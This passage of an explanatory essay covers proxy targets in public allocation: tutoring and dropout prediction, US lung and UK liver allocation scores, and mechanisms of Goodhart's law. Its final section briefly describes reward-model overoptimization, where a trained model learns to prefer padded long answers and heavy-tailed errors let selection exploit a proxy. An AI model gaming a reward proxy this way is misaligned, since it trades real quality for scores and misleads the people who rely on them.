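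COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, also failed the test. The permissible outcome was another arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 when the test required 0.025 or less. Coston treats any failure as inconclusive because the analyst may have too little data. Even a score that passes, by predicting arrests far better than it predicts race, could still be a poor guide to crime.

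### Risk and benefit

In the healthcare case, even a perfect measure of need would not measure how much each patient would benefit from the programme. According to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the study, its key assumption is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The tutoring district has the same problem, because in the earlier example the pupil most likely to fail was not the one who gained most from a tutor.

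Liu and colleagues set out the alternatives in the notation of causal inference. Let Y(0) be 1 if a pupil would repeat the year without a tutor and 0 otherwise, let Y(1) be the same with a tutor, and let X stand for the pupil's records. E means the average over pupils with those records. A model could then estimate any of these:

- the risk without help, E[Y(0) | X]
- the benefit of help, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]
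- the recorded risk, E[Y | X], which is how often similar pupils repeated the year in the past, whatever help they had

Models trained on existing records usually estimate the recorded risk, which can be the most misleading of the three. Suppose the district has 100 places for 150 pupils in three groups of 50. In the past, it gave tutors to 80 percent of pupils with dyslexia and to nobody in the other two groups.

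| Group | Recorded risk | Risk without a tutor | Risk with a tutor | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long absences | 80% | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Dyslexia | 28% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| New to the district | 40% | 40% | 24% | 16 points |

The recorded risk for dyslexic pupils is only 28% because 80% of them had tutors, and their risk is 20% with a tutor and 60% without (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28). If the district ranks pupils by recorded risk, it takes those tutors away and can expect 80 of the 150 pupils to repeat the year. If it ranks them by risk without a tutor, it tutors the absent and dyslexic pupils and can expect 68 repeats. If it ranks them by how much a tutor would reduce their risk, it tutors the dyslexic and new pupils and can expect 62. With no tutoring, it could expect 90.

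*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) describes a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. In the data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who used the model to admit only high-risk patients would have sent patients with asthma home.

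Zezulka and Genin also report that Swiss job training tended to work better for people at higher risk of long-term unemployment, but that these people had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between women and men without raising long-term unemployment overall. Officials who wanted efficiency and officials who wanted to help the worst-off could therefore have supported the same policy, but they could not have learned this from a forecast of who would stay unemployed.

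Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person under each option. The district would estimate both the "without a tutor" and "with a tutor" columns. A board member who wants to prevent as many repeated years as possible can then rank pupils by the difference between the columns, and a colleague who puts the worst-off first can rank them by the "without" column. They can use the same model without first agreeing on an objective, which removes part of the difficulty Coyle and Weller describe. But the district has never tutored the absent or new pupils, so it would have to tutor some of them to find out how tutoring affects them.

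### Wisconsin's early warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 pieces of information to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled pupils in grades 5 to 8 as low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, as did 83 percent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high risk.

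The system predicted graduation fairly well. To find out whether it helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off between the high-risk and moderate-risk labels. A pupil was labelled high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. A pupil with an estimate of 0.754 was high-risk and one with 0.756 was moderate-risk, although the two were almost identical in other respects. Any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should therefore come from the label and from whatever schools did in response.

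The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the effect could be large or there could be none. The estimate covers only pupils near the cut-off, and the effect may have been larger or smaller for pupils far less likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to act on the labels.

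Trials of other warning systems haven't settled the matter. In a 2014 trial at 73 schools in three Midwestern states, one system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* reports that it also reduced course failures, but Perdomo and colleagues report an effect only on absence.

The Wisconsin scores were also too pessimistic for everyone, but especially for white pupils. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these non-white pupils later than the white pupils because their scores were more accurate.

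Perdomo and colleagues then ask whether the state needed individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated by income and race, and five schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. A model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and demographics, could identify a group of pupils just as suitable for help. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be a "much more actionable" way to raise graduation rates.

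Perdomo and colleagues assume that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, in which case the exact order among those pupils hardly matters. But if some gain ten times as much as others, as the dyslexic pupils do in the example above, the order matters a great deal, and the state would want to know each pupil's likely benefit instead of their risk. They also warn against applying their conclusion to places as different as New York City.

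### Better predictions or more places

Some agencies look for the people at greatest risk, whatever those people stand to gain. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask how such an agency should spend its money. It can improve its predictions, or it can screen more people, for instance by hiring caseworkers to interview them. They measure success as the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds:

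V = the probability that a person is in the lowest α by prediction, given that the person is in the lowest β in fact

Here α is the share of the population the agency can screen, and β is the share that counts as worst-off. In the basic model, outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves, so the quality of the predictions depends only on R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain.

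Suppose the district wants to find the 200 worst-off of its 1,000 pupils, can interview 200, and has predictions with an R² of 0.25. The formula gives V = 0.44, so the district would find about 87 of them. Raising R² to 0.35 would increase that to about 98, while keeping the old predictions and interviewing 300 pupils would increase it to about 115. The extra interviews would therefore find more of these pupils for the money, unless they cost more than about two and a half times as much as improving the predictions.

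Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that screening more people usually helps more than improving the predictions, except when the predictions explain almost nothing or almost everything. They found much the same in records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. The result assumes that screening someone unnecessarily does no harm. That is reasonable for a short interview, but giving a tutor to a pupil who doesn't need one uses up a place that another pupil could have had.

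Scarcity also matters for how an agency turns a ranking into places. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict priority, where the top category gets every place until all its members have one, with weighted shares, where each category gets a fixed part of the total. Its example uses shelter data from a large North American city and assumes that families come before single adults and that there is housing for only 5 percent of people. Strict priority would house 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of other people, since more of the refugees are in families. The difference is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance of housing would be 26 percent higher. If families got 70 percent of the places and single adults 30 percent, it would be 13 percent higher.

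Moon and Guha warn that under strict priority such relative gaps can grow without limit as places become scarcer, but this requires a group with almost nobody in the top category. In their own example, the gap stays at 26 percent while only families get places and narrows once single adults start to get them. The example shows that "help the most vulnerable first" is an incomplete goal, because officials could carry it out either way and different people would get housing. It is a simulation with invented weights, so it doesn't show how any city's system works.

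### Proxies inside rules

Some researchers would give up this use of prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, disputes its legitimacy in decisions with serious consequences, as Liu and colleagues note. But an agency that drops its model and goes back to written rules will still use proxies.

American schools have long treated eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches as a sign of need, and Perdomo and colleagues use it to identify low-income pupils in Wisconsin. In Nevada, so many pupils came to qualify that eligibility no longer separated the poorest from the rest. The tutoring district's rule about families earning less than $40,000 has a similar weakness. The child of an artist with a low income and a lot of wealth, an example from Jacobs and Wallach, would meet the district's income test, but a child from a family with four children, large debts and $41,000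 a year would not.

Rules can also measure the right quantity badly. Universal Credit, the UK's main welfare benefit, depends on a claimant's monthly income. The system counted the wages that arrived within a one-month period that started when the person applied. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report that gives the example of someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April. If both payments fell in the same period, the system would treat the person as earning £2,000 a month and cut the next benefit payment. The developers could have found the error by moving the start date and checking whether the result changed.

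Points systems have the same gap between goal and target. The VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire that Los Angeles has used for housing, adds up answers that stand in for a person's vulnerability. According to Liu and colleagues, its developer has announced that cities should phase it out.

Proxies in rules can be harder to challenge than a model's target. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with illness because the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. A rule about school lunches may stand for family income, the need for a tutor, or something a legislature once found easy to count. A critic can't show that the rule measures the wrong thing until somebody specifies what it is meant to measure.

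## Two organ allocation systems that replaced categories with scores

An agency that replaces categories with a score has to represent numerically everything the categories used to do. The United States switched to a score for allocating donated lungs in March 2023. Over the next three months, patients with blood type O, who make up about half of the waiting list, received fewer transplants than before. The score's designers had expected the opposite because of an error in a simulation. The United Kingdom made a similar change for livers in 2018. Its score seems to have worked much as its designers specified, but doctors have since disagreed about whether the designers chose the right objective.

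### The old order and the new score for lungs

Type O lungs are compatible with patients of every blood type, so patients of all four types may compete for them. Type O patients can generally take lungs only from type O donors, while type AB patients can take lungs from donors of any blood type.

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the old system ranked patients for each donor's lungs. A computer sorted patients into 36 ordered categories based on age, blood type and distance. Among people aged 12 or over within 250 nautical miles, patients with the donor's blood type came before those with a different but compatible type. Within each category, a lung allocation score ranked patients by their risk of dying without a transplant and their prospects after one. A patient with an identical blood type 249 nautical miles away would rank above a much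 sicker patient with a compatible type 251 nautical miles away.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the American allocation rules, replaced these categories with a composite allocation score. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

| What earns points | Maximum points |
| --- | --- |
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 |
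| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 |
| Being unusually short or tall | 5 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |
| Low travel costs | 5 |
| Other advantages of being near the donor | 5 |

Each attribute has a rating from 0 to 100 percent, and a patient's points for that attribute are the rating multiplied by the maximum points. For example, a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608 percent gets 0.75608 × 25 = 18.902 points for urgency. Statistical models predict the two kinds of survival, but the overall score is a points system because a committee chose the weights.

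The OPTN's lung committee used several methods to choose the weights. One was to infer the weights implied by the old order, much as Björkegren and colleagues did for PROGRESA. For lungs from adult donors, the implied weights were 81 percent for distance, 10 percent for medical priority, 5 percent for blood type and 4 percent for age. An exercise open to patients, doctors and the public produced very different weights. The 196 participants compared the attributes in pairs, and their answers gave distance about 10 percent and each kind of survival about a quarter. They also gave past organ donors about 12 percent, but the committee settled on 5 percent, because such patients very rarely need lungs and the extra weight would have had to come from other attributes.

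The committee then asked what different weights would do. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used machine learning to show the committee how much of one goal it would have to give up to gain more of another. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the national transplant data, simulated six versions of the score. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for people who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. In the simulation of the version the OPTN adopted, deaths on the list fell from 435 to 260, and the median distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles.

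### Less than half a point for type O

The score offered 5 points for blood type, but no patient could get more than 0.455. The committee had put blood type, antibodies and height on one curve, which depends only on the share of donors that each of them rules out. If p is that share, then:

points = 5 × (100ᵖ − 1) / 99

Blood type rules out 50.02 percent of donors for a type O patient, so p is 0.5002. Since 100 to the power of 0.5002 is about 10.01, the patient gets 5 × (10.01 − 1) / 99 = 0.455 points. Only someone who could not accept lungs from any donor would get all 5 points.

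The curve is steep because a patient who can use 2 donors in 100 has twice as good a chance as a patient who can use 1, whereas the difference between 97 and 98 hardly matters. Miller and Alcorn say the common curve moves the comparison of blood type with height or antibodies from "an ethical conversation" to measurable medical criteria. But the data determine only p. The committee chose the shape of the curve, and a straight line would have given type O patients 2.5 points.

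The table shows the points for each blood type under the original score and after the OPTN corrected it in September 2023.

| Blood type | Share of donors who are compatible | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O | 50% | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 62% | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 86% | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Under the original score, a type O patient was 0.41 points ahead of an otherwise identical type A patient. The score gave up to 25 points for expected survival over the five years after a transplant, or about 0.0137 points a day. The type A patient would therefore come first if the model expected that patient to live 30 days longer after the transplant. Differences in urgency, age and distance could also outweigh the 0.41 points.

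The share of compatible donors is also an imperfect proxy for how easily a patient can get lungs, because it leaves out competition. Type O patients can use half of all donated lungs, but patients of every other blood type can use those lungs too. Type B patients can also use the roughly 12 percent of lungs that come from type B donors, for which they compete only with each other and with type AB patients.

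### The simulation that hid the problem

The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. Swanner explains in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) that the committee decided against this because the simulations predicted that type O patients would gain under every version of the score. More points seemed likely to disadvantage patients with other blood types.

In the simulations reported by Valapour and colleagues, the transplant rate for type O patients rose from 1.54 per patient-year of waiting to between 1.84 and 1.93, while the rates for all other types fell. But the simulation program let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the extra type O transplants used lungs that a type O patient could not have received in reality.

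The published results contained a clue, because 51.1 to 51.4 percent of recipients in the simulated new system had type O blood, while just under 50 percent of lung donors in 2019 did (1,375 of 2,751). Even if every type O lung had gone to a type O patient, the simulated share would have been slightly too high. The comparison is imprecise because the simulation also covered 2018 and one donor's lungs can go to two people. Still, it was odd that almost no type O lungs went to other patients in a system that had stopped favouring identical blood types.

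The OPTN did plan to count transplants by blood type after the launch, and it received the first three months' figures in July 2023. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 in the three months before the launch to 276 in the three months after, while transplants for every other type had risen. Type O patients' share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 percent, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 percent.

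Type O patients were also waiting longer and were sicker than other patients when they got their lungs, although they had been no sicker when they joined the list. Transplant programmes can ask a review board for an exception, which gives a patient a higher score, and OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* found that registrations with such requests had risen from 38 to 120. The report doesn't divide these by blood type, but Lyden and colleagues, whose study of the correction appears below, say that type O patients used exceptions disproportionately. When registry staff investigated why the real figures differed from the predictions, they found the error in the simulation.

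These figures suggest that the old order protected type O patients much more strongly than the new score did. They don't prove this, because the OPTN changed how it treated distance and urgency at the same time, and it wanted some of these lungs to go to very sick patients with compatible blood types. The protection was known, since Miller and Alcorn mention putting identical blood types first as one way the OPTN had dealt with biological disadvantages. But the old categories did not state how much protection they gave, so nobody could copy the amount into the new score.

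The attempt to estimate how much weight the old order gave blood type may even have been misleading. The committee gave blood type 5 percent of the new score partly because the estimate for the old order was about 5 percent, but the two figures measure different things. A type O patient competing for type O lungs had the full advantage of an identical blood type under the old order, whereas the new curve gave the same patient 9 percent of the available blood type points.

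### What the correction changed

The committee considered 11 new scales for blood type. Some restored priority for identical types, and others gave points according to how many patients were waiting for each compatible donor. It also considered basing type O patients' points on the urgency points that recent recipients had at transplant, but worried that it would have to keep updating such figures and would be "chasing" solutions.

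It settled on stretching the old scale so that type O patients got all 5 points. The new formula divides each p by 0.5002, the largest value for any blood type, and uses a gentler curve:

points = 5 × (25^(p / 0.5002) − 1) / 24

For type O, the exponent is 1 and the result is 5 × 24 / 24 = 5. A type A patient now needed about 343 more days of expected survival, instead of 30, to make up the difference. A linear scale from 0 to 5 would also have given types A and B more points, but the estimated median distance would have been 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the scale the committee chose.

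The OPTN took public comments for two weeks instead of the usual 45 days, and the change took effect on 27 September 2023. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about six and a half months on each side of that date. Their study covered 2,803 adults waiting before the correction and 2,759 waiting after it, with some people in both groups. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and transplant centre to compare similar patients.

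Before the correction, type O patients received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of similar type A patients. Afterwards, they received them at 0.52 times that earlier type A rate, an increase of 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 47 percent). The rates for the other types did not change significantly, and type O patients still had the lowest rate.

Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. Because the number of donors had changed between the two periods, they held the total number of transplants constant and changed only the shares. The deaths in the table include patients who became too sick for a transplant.

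| Blood type | Transplants, original points | Transplants, corrected points | Deaths, original points | Deaths, corrected points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O | 696.3 | 754.1 | 62.7 | 58.1 |
| A | 727.6 | 679.1 | 30.8 | 34.9 |
| B | 227.6 | 218.1 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| AB | 73.2 | 73.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 1,724.7 | 1,724.7 | 104.5 | 104.6 |

Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, roughly five in six of which would otherwise have gone to type A patients and the rest to type B patients. About 4.6 fewer type O patients would have died, and about 4.8 more patients with types A and B, so the total number of deaths would have barely changed, although the method did not require that. Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because it assumes that the correction alone caused the change in relative transplant rates. If the estimate is about right, the case for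 the correction rests on fairness between blood types, not on saving more lives.

The correction also unintentionally reduced the advantage of taller patients. Before it, a patient 175 centimetres tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of a similar patient who was 160 centimetres tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42. Because the score adds the points for every attribute into one total, changing the points for one attribute changes how much all the others count. Lyden and colleagues warn that the direction of such effects can be hard to predict.

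The original score had succeeded by some measures. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the death rate on the waiting list was 29 percent lower in the first year of the new system than in the period before it. Between the last months of the old system and the first months of the new one, the death rate fell by about 32 percent even among type O patients, whose transplant rate fell by about 15 percent, according to monitoring figures that Lyden and colleagues cite. These are comparisons over time, so other changes may account for part of the improvement. But they fit the committee's expectation that sending lungs to the sickest patients would prevent deaths. An overall death rate would have given the committee no reason to look at blood type.

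### Lung allocation since 2025

The gap between blood types remained after the correction. In October 2025 the lung committee compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the score was introduced. According to its minutes (OPTN, 2025), transplant rates had risen for patients of every blood type, but least for type O. Type O patients were further behind the others, in relative terms, than they had been under the old categories. Some type O lungs were still going to patients with other blood types who were not especially ill.

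Changing the scale again could do little, because type O patients already had the maximum of 5 points. The best scale analysts found within that limit removed type A patients' remaining points and helped type O patients only slightly. Raising the weight of blood type worked better. In simulations with weights of up to 50 percent, the gap narrowed as the weight rose, while total deaths and travel distance stayed about the same.

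A committee member asked which weight would make the share of patients who get a transplant, their waiting time, and the transplant rate most equal across blood types. The presenter replied that they could consider how to combine the three measures. "Equal access" had been the aim for years, but the committee still had to decide how to measure it.

The committee's chair planned to propose more priority for type O patients to the OPTN's board. The board was also dealing with organ recovery organisations that sometimes offered lungs to a patient who was not next on the list, often because time was running out. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, said that this had become more common after the new score began, especially where travel distances and logistical difficulties had grown. A representative of one recovery organisation replied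 that it had done so only five times that year, mostly because the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit. The practice may also have hurt type O patients, who received 87 percent of type O donors' lungs when organisations followed the list and 78 percent when they did not.

On 20 November 2025 the board decided to give more weight to distance by raising placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent of the score and reducing every other weight in proportion (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*). The maximum for blood type, for example, falls from 5 points to 5 × 85/90 = 4.7222. According to the board's minutes (OPTN, 2025), the hurried timetable had limited the modelling, and weights above 15 percent were associated with rising deaths on the waiting list.

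Because all the other weights shrink by the same proportion, two patients at the same distance from the donor keep their order. But a nearby patient with another blood type can now more easily outrank a type O patient who is far away. Patients who can use fewer donors are more likely to need lungs from far away, so a weight on distance can affect them more even though its formula doesn't include blood type.

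The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, says the change took effect in May 2026 despite unanimous opposition from the lung committee. The board used an emergency procedure, so the OPTN was still collecting public comments in July. Vikram Pattanayak, a laboratory director, commented that out-of-sequence offers seemed to have fallen considerably before the board approved the change. If so, a further fall would not by itself show that the new weight had worked. LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs, supported the aim but asked the board to explain why it had not followed its own experts' recommendation.

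### Livers and the five-year limit

The British liver score is closer to an objective function than the American lung score because it ranks patients by a single predicted quantity. Before March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, offered livers to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients, largely by need. The new scheme offers many livers directly to named patients across the country, whom it ranks by a transplant benefit score calculated from 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor.

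To calculate the benefit, the computer predicts two survival curves, one with this liver and one without a transplant. A survival curve gives the chance that the patient is still alive at each moment. The area under it, up to some date, is the average time the patient can expect to live before that date. If S₁(t) is the chance of being alive after t days with the transplant and S₀(t) is the chance without it, the benefit is the area between the curves over five years:

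benefit = ∫₀¹⁸²⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

A simple example illustrates the calculation using whole years. Suppose a patient's average chances of being alive during each of the next five years are 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent without a transplant. She can expect 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6 years of life over those five years. If her chances with the transplant are 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82 percent, she can expect 4.3 years. The benefit is 2.7 years, or about 986 days. The calculation leaves out any years she gains after the fifth.

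Attia and colleagues examined how this affects patients of different ages in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024). They took blood results and ages from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, filled in the score's other inputs with representative invented values, and calculated the predictions. The older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual British measure of liver disease, with a median of 56 in both groups.

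| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days alive without a transplant, out of five years | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients' predicted benefit was nearly twice as large, and almost all of the difference came from the top row. Most patients do well for five years after a transplant, so the limit leaves little room for younger patients to do better. A score designed to combine need with benefit therefore ranks these two age groups almost entirely by predicted survival without a transplant. Attia and colleagues found that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while the severity of their disease was still below the usual threshold for joining the list, whereas many younger patients had to become extremely ill first.

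Some of the same researchers had described a different fault in *The Lancet* in 2023. For some patients, adding liver cancer to the record made the model predict a longer life without a transplant, which lowered their score. This probably happened because doctors list cancer patients while their tumours are small and their livers still work fairly well, so the cancer patients in the records lived longer than others on the list. Similar selection made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data that Zezulka and Genin describe.

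The scheme's defenders can point to its results. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers simulated ranking patients by need alone, by survival after a transplant alone, and by the difference between the two. They chose the difference after comparing deaths on the list and years of life under each. In the scheme's first two years, the death rate on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became more equal across age groups. If older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, a scheme meant to prevent deaths on the list should give them priority.

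Attia and colleagues reply that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions, a question that better data could settle. They also object that deaths on the list are too narrow a test, which is a disagreement about what the scheme is for. A 30-year-old who waits may survive but lose years of health, work or family life, and the number of deaths doesn't include those losses.

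### How quickly people found the faults

The OPTN had its first figures on type O lung transplants 126 days after the new lung score began, and it had changed the points by day 202. The published criticisms of the liver score came about five and six years after its launch.

Part of the difference is that the lung committee had predicted that type O transplants would rise and had arranged to count them, so a fall was hard to dismiss. Blood type is also a single recorded fact, and the committee had already said that type O patients should have fair access. The liver scheme's main measures, by contrast, were improving, and Attia and colleagues had to recalculate the predictions for equally ill patients to see the effect of age clearly.

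The faults also called for different kinds of repair. The missing blood-type check was clearly an error once registry staff had found it, although the committee still had to choose how many points to give. The cancer anomaly is similar, since nobody wants a model to treat a tumour as a favourable sign. The five-year limit is harder to classify. Doctors who want to prevent deaths on the waiting list may consider it reasonable, while those who want livers to give as many years of life as possible will consider it a specification error. A longer limit would probably send more livers to patients in their thirties, and some patients in their sixties would die waiting as a result.

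## What optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

In the tutoring district's old records, pupils who repeated ninth grade had usually learned less than the others. Suppose the board tells its schools to halve the number of repeated years. A head teacher can do this by improving teaching or by promoting pupils who would otherwise have failed. If enough heads choose promotion, a repeated year stops being a good sign of how much a pupil has learned, even though the old records were accurate.

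The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law similarly holds that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

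Neither law explains why the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional: a high score usually reflects some lucky error as well as real merit, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
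- Extremal: very high scores come from situations unlike those in the records. Pupils with 30 absences may need more help than pupils with 10, but a pupil who has missed 170 of 180 school days has probably moved away.
- Causal: the agency raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers software that learns to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
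- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### Choosing the highest scores

The regressional mechanism operates even if nobody reacts to the measure. Let G be how much a tutor would help a pupil, and let X be the error in the district's estimate of G, so the proxy is M = G + X. Suppose G and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between M and G is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which would be respectable for a measure of this kind.

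For a standard normal quantity, the mean of the top 10 percent is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by 0.1, which is 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the top 10 percent of pupils have a mean score of 1.755 × 1.414 = 2.48. On average, merit and error contribute equally to that score, so the pupils' mean merit is half of it, or 1.24. If the district could select on merit, G, directly, the mean would be 1.75.

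| Share chosen | Mean score | Mean true value | Mean true value, perfect choice | Correlation of score and true value among those chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |

The proxy always delivers 71 percent of the gain from a perfect choice, and a stricter choice never makes the result worse. But the shortfall grows, from 0.51 for the top 10 percent to 0.79 for the top 1 percent. A district that treats the scores as forecasts of benefit will also expect twice the benefit it gets. It can correct the forecast by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat because this kind of correction is available. Halving the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same pupils get tutors.

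### When a few errors are very large

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. Suppose instead that 10,000 people apply for something and the agency measures 99 percent of them perfectly, but a clerical mistake adds 10 to the scores of the other 100. The correlation between score and true value is still 0.71. If the agency takes the top 10 percent, it selects all 100 people with inflated scores and the 900 best of the rest, and the mean true value of the whole group is 1.62. If it takes the top 1 percent, it selects only the 100 people with inflated scores. Their mean true value is 0, the same as if the agency had chosen at random.

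Even stricter selection would help in this case, because the errors are all the same size and true value determines how the affected options rank against each other. This no longer holds if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. However high the cut-off is, some errors are then large enough to lift an option above it on their own.

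Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors in a proxy can remove the whole gain from selection. They assume that the error is independent of the true value, has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. As the cut-off rises, the mean true value of those above it then approaches the average for everyone, because when the true value and the error add up to a very large total, the error alone almost certainly produced it. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the mean true value of those selected instead rises without limit.

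Beyond some point, stricter selection can also lower the average true value of the candidates chosen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution). As selection gets stricter, the mean true value of the chosen candidates rises and then drops sharply back to the average for all candidates. A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to worse candidates than the scores just above the cut-off.

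El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning for such cases against choosing a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14 percent. Choosing the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would be far too cautious for bell-curve errors, as the table above shows, so an agency needs to know both how good the proxy is on average and how large its worst errors are.

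A system can produce large errors by changing the people it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a website that recommends items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the site has already shown. They compared 100,000 versions of the recommendation software using a measure that underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 for real satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539. This is a toy example, but it shows why a high correlation across many possible systems is weak evidence of how good the top-scoring one is.

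Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that imitates people's ratings of answers. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that most of the scores looked roughly normal, which is some evidence that errors are light-tailed in practice. Their reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the answers' quality, which they doubt.

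### Paying for what can be measured

Rewarding people on an accurate measure can still do damage if the measure covers only part of their job. Critics of paying teachers by test results have long argued that teachers would neglect encouraging curiosity and teaching writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) identifies conditions under which the critics are right and the best bonus is zero.

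Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed fee. They assume that the contractor finds an hour of attention equally burdensome on either task, that the contractor willingly does some work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless to the owner if the unmeasured task gets no attention.

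With any bonus, the contractor earns more by spending every hour on the measured task, and the job becomes worthless. With no bonus, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the hours as the owner asks. A fixed fee is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

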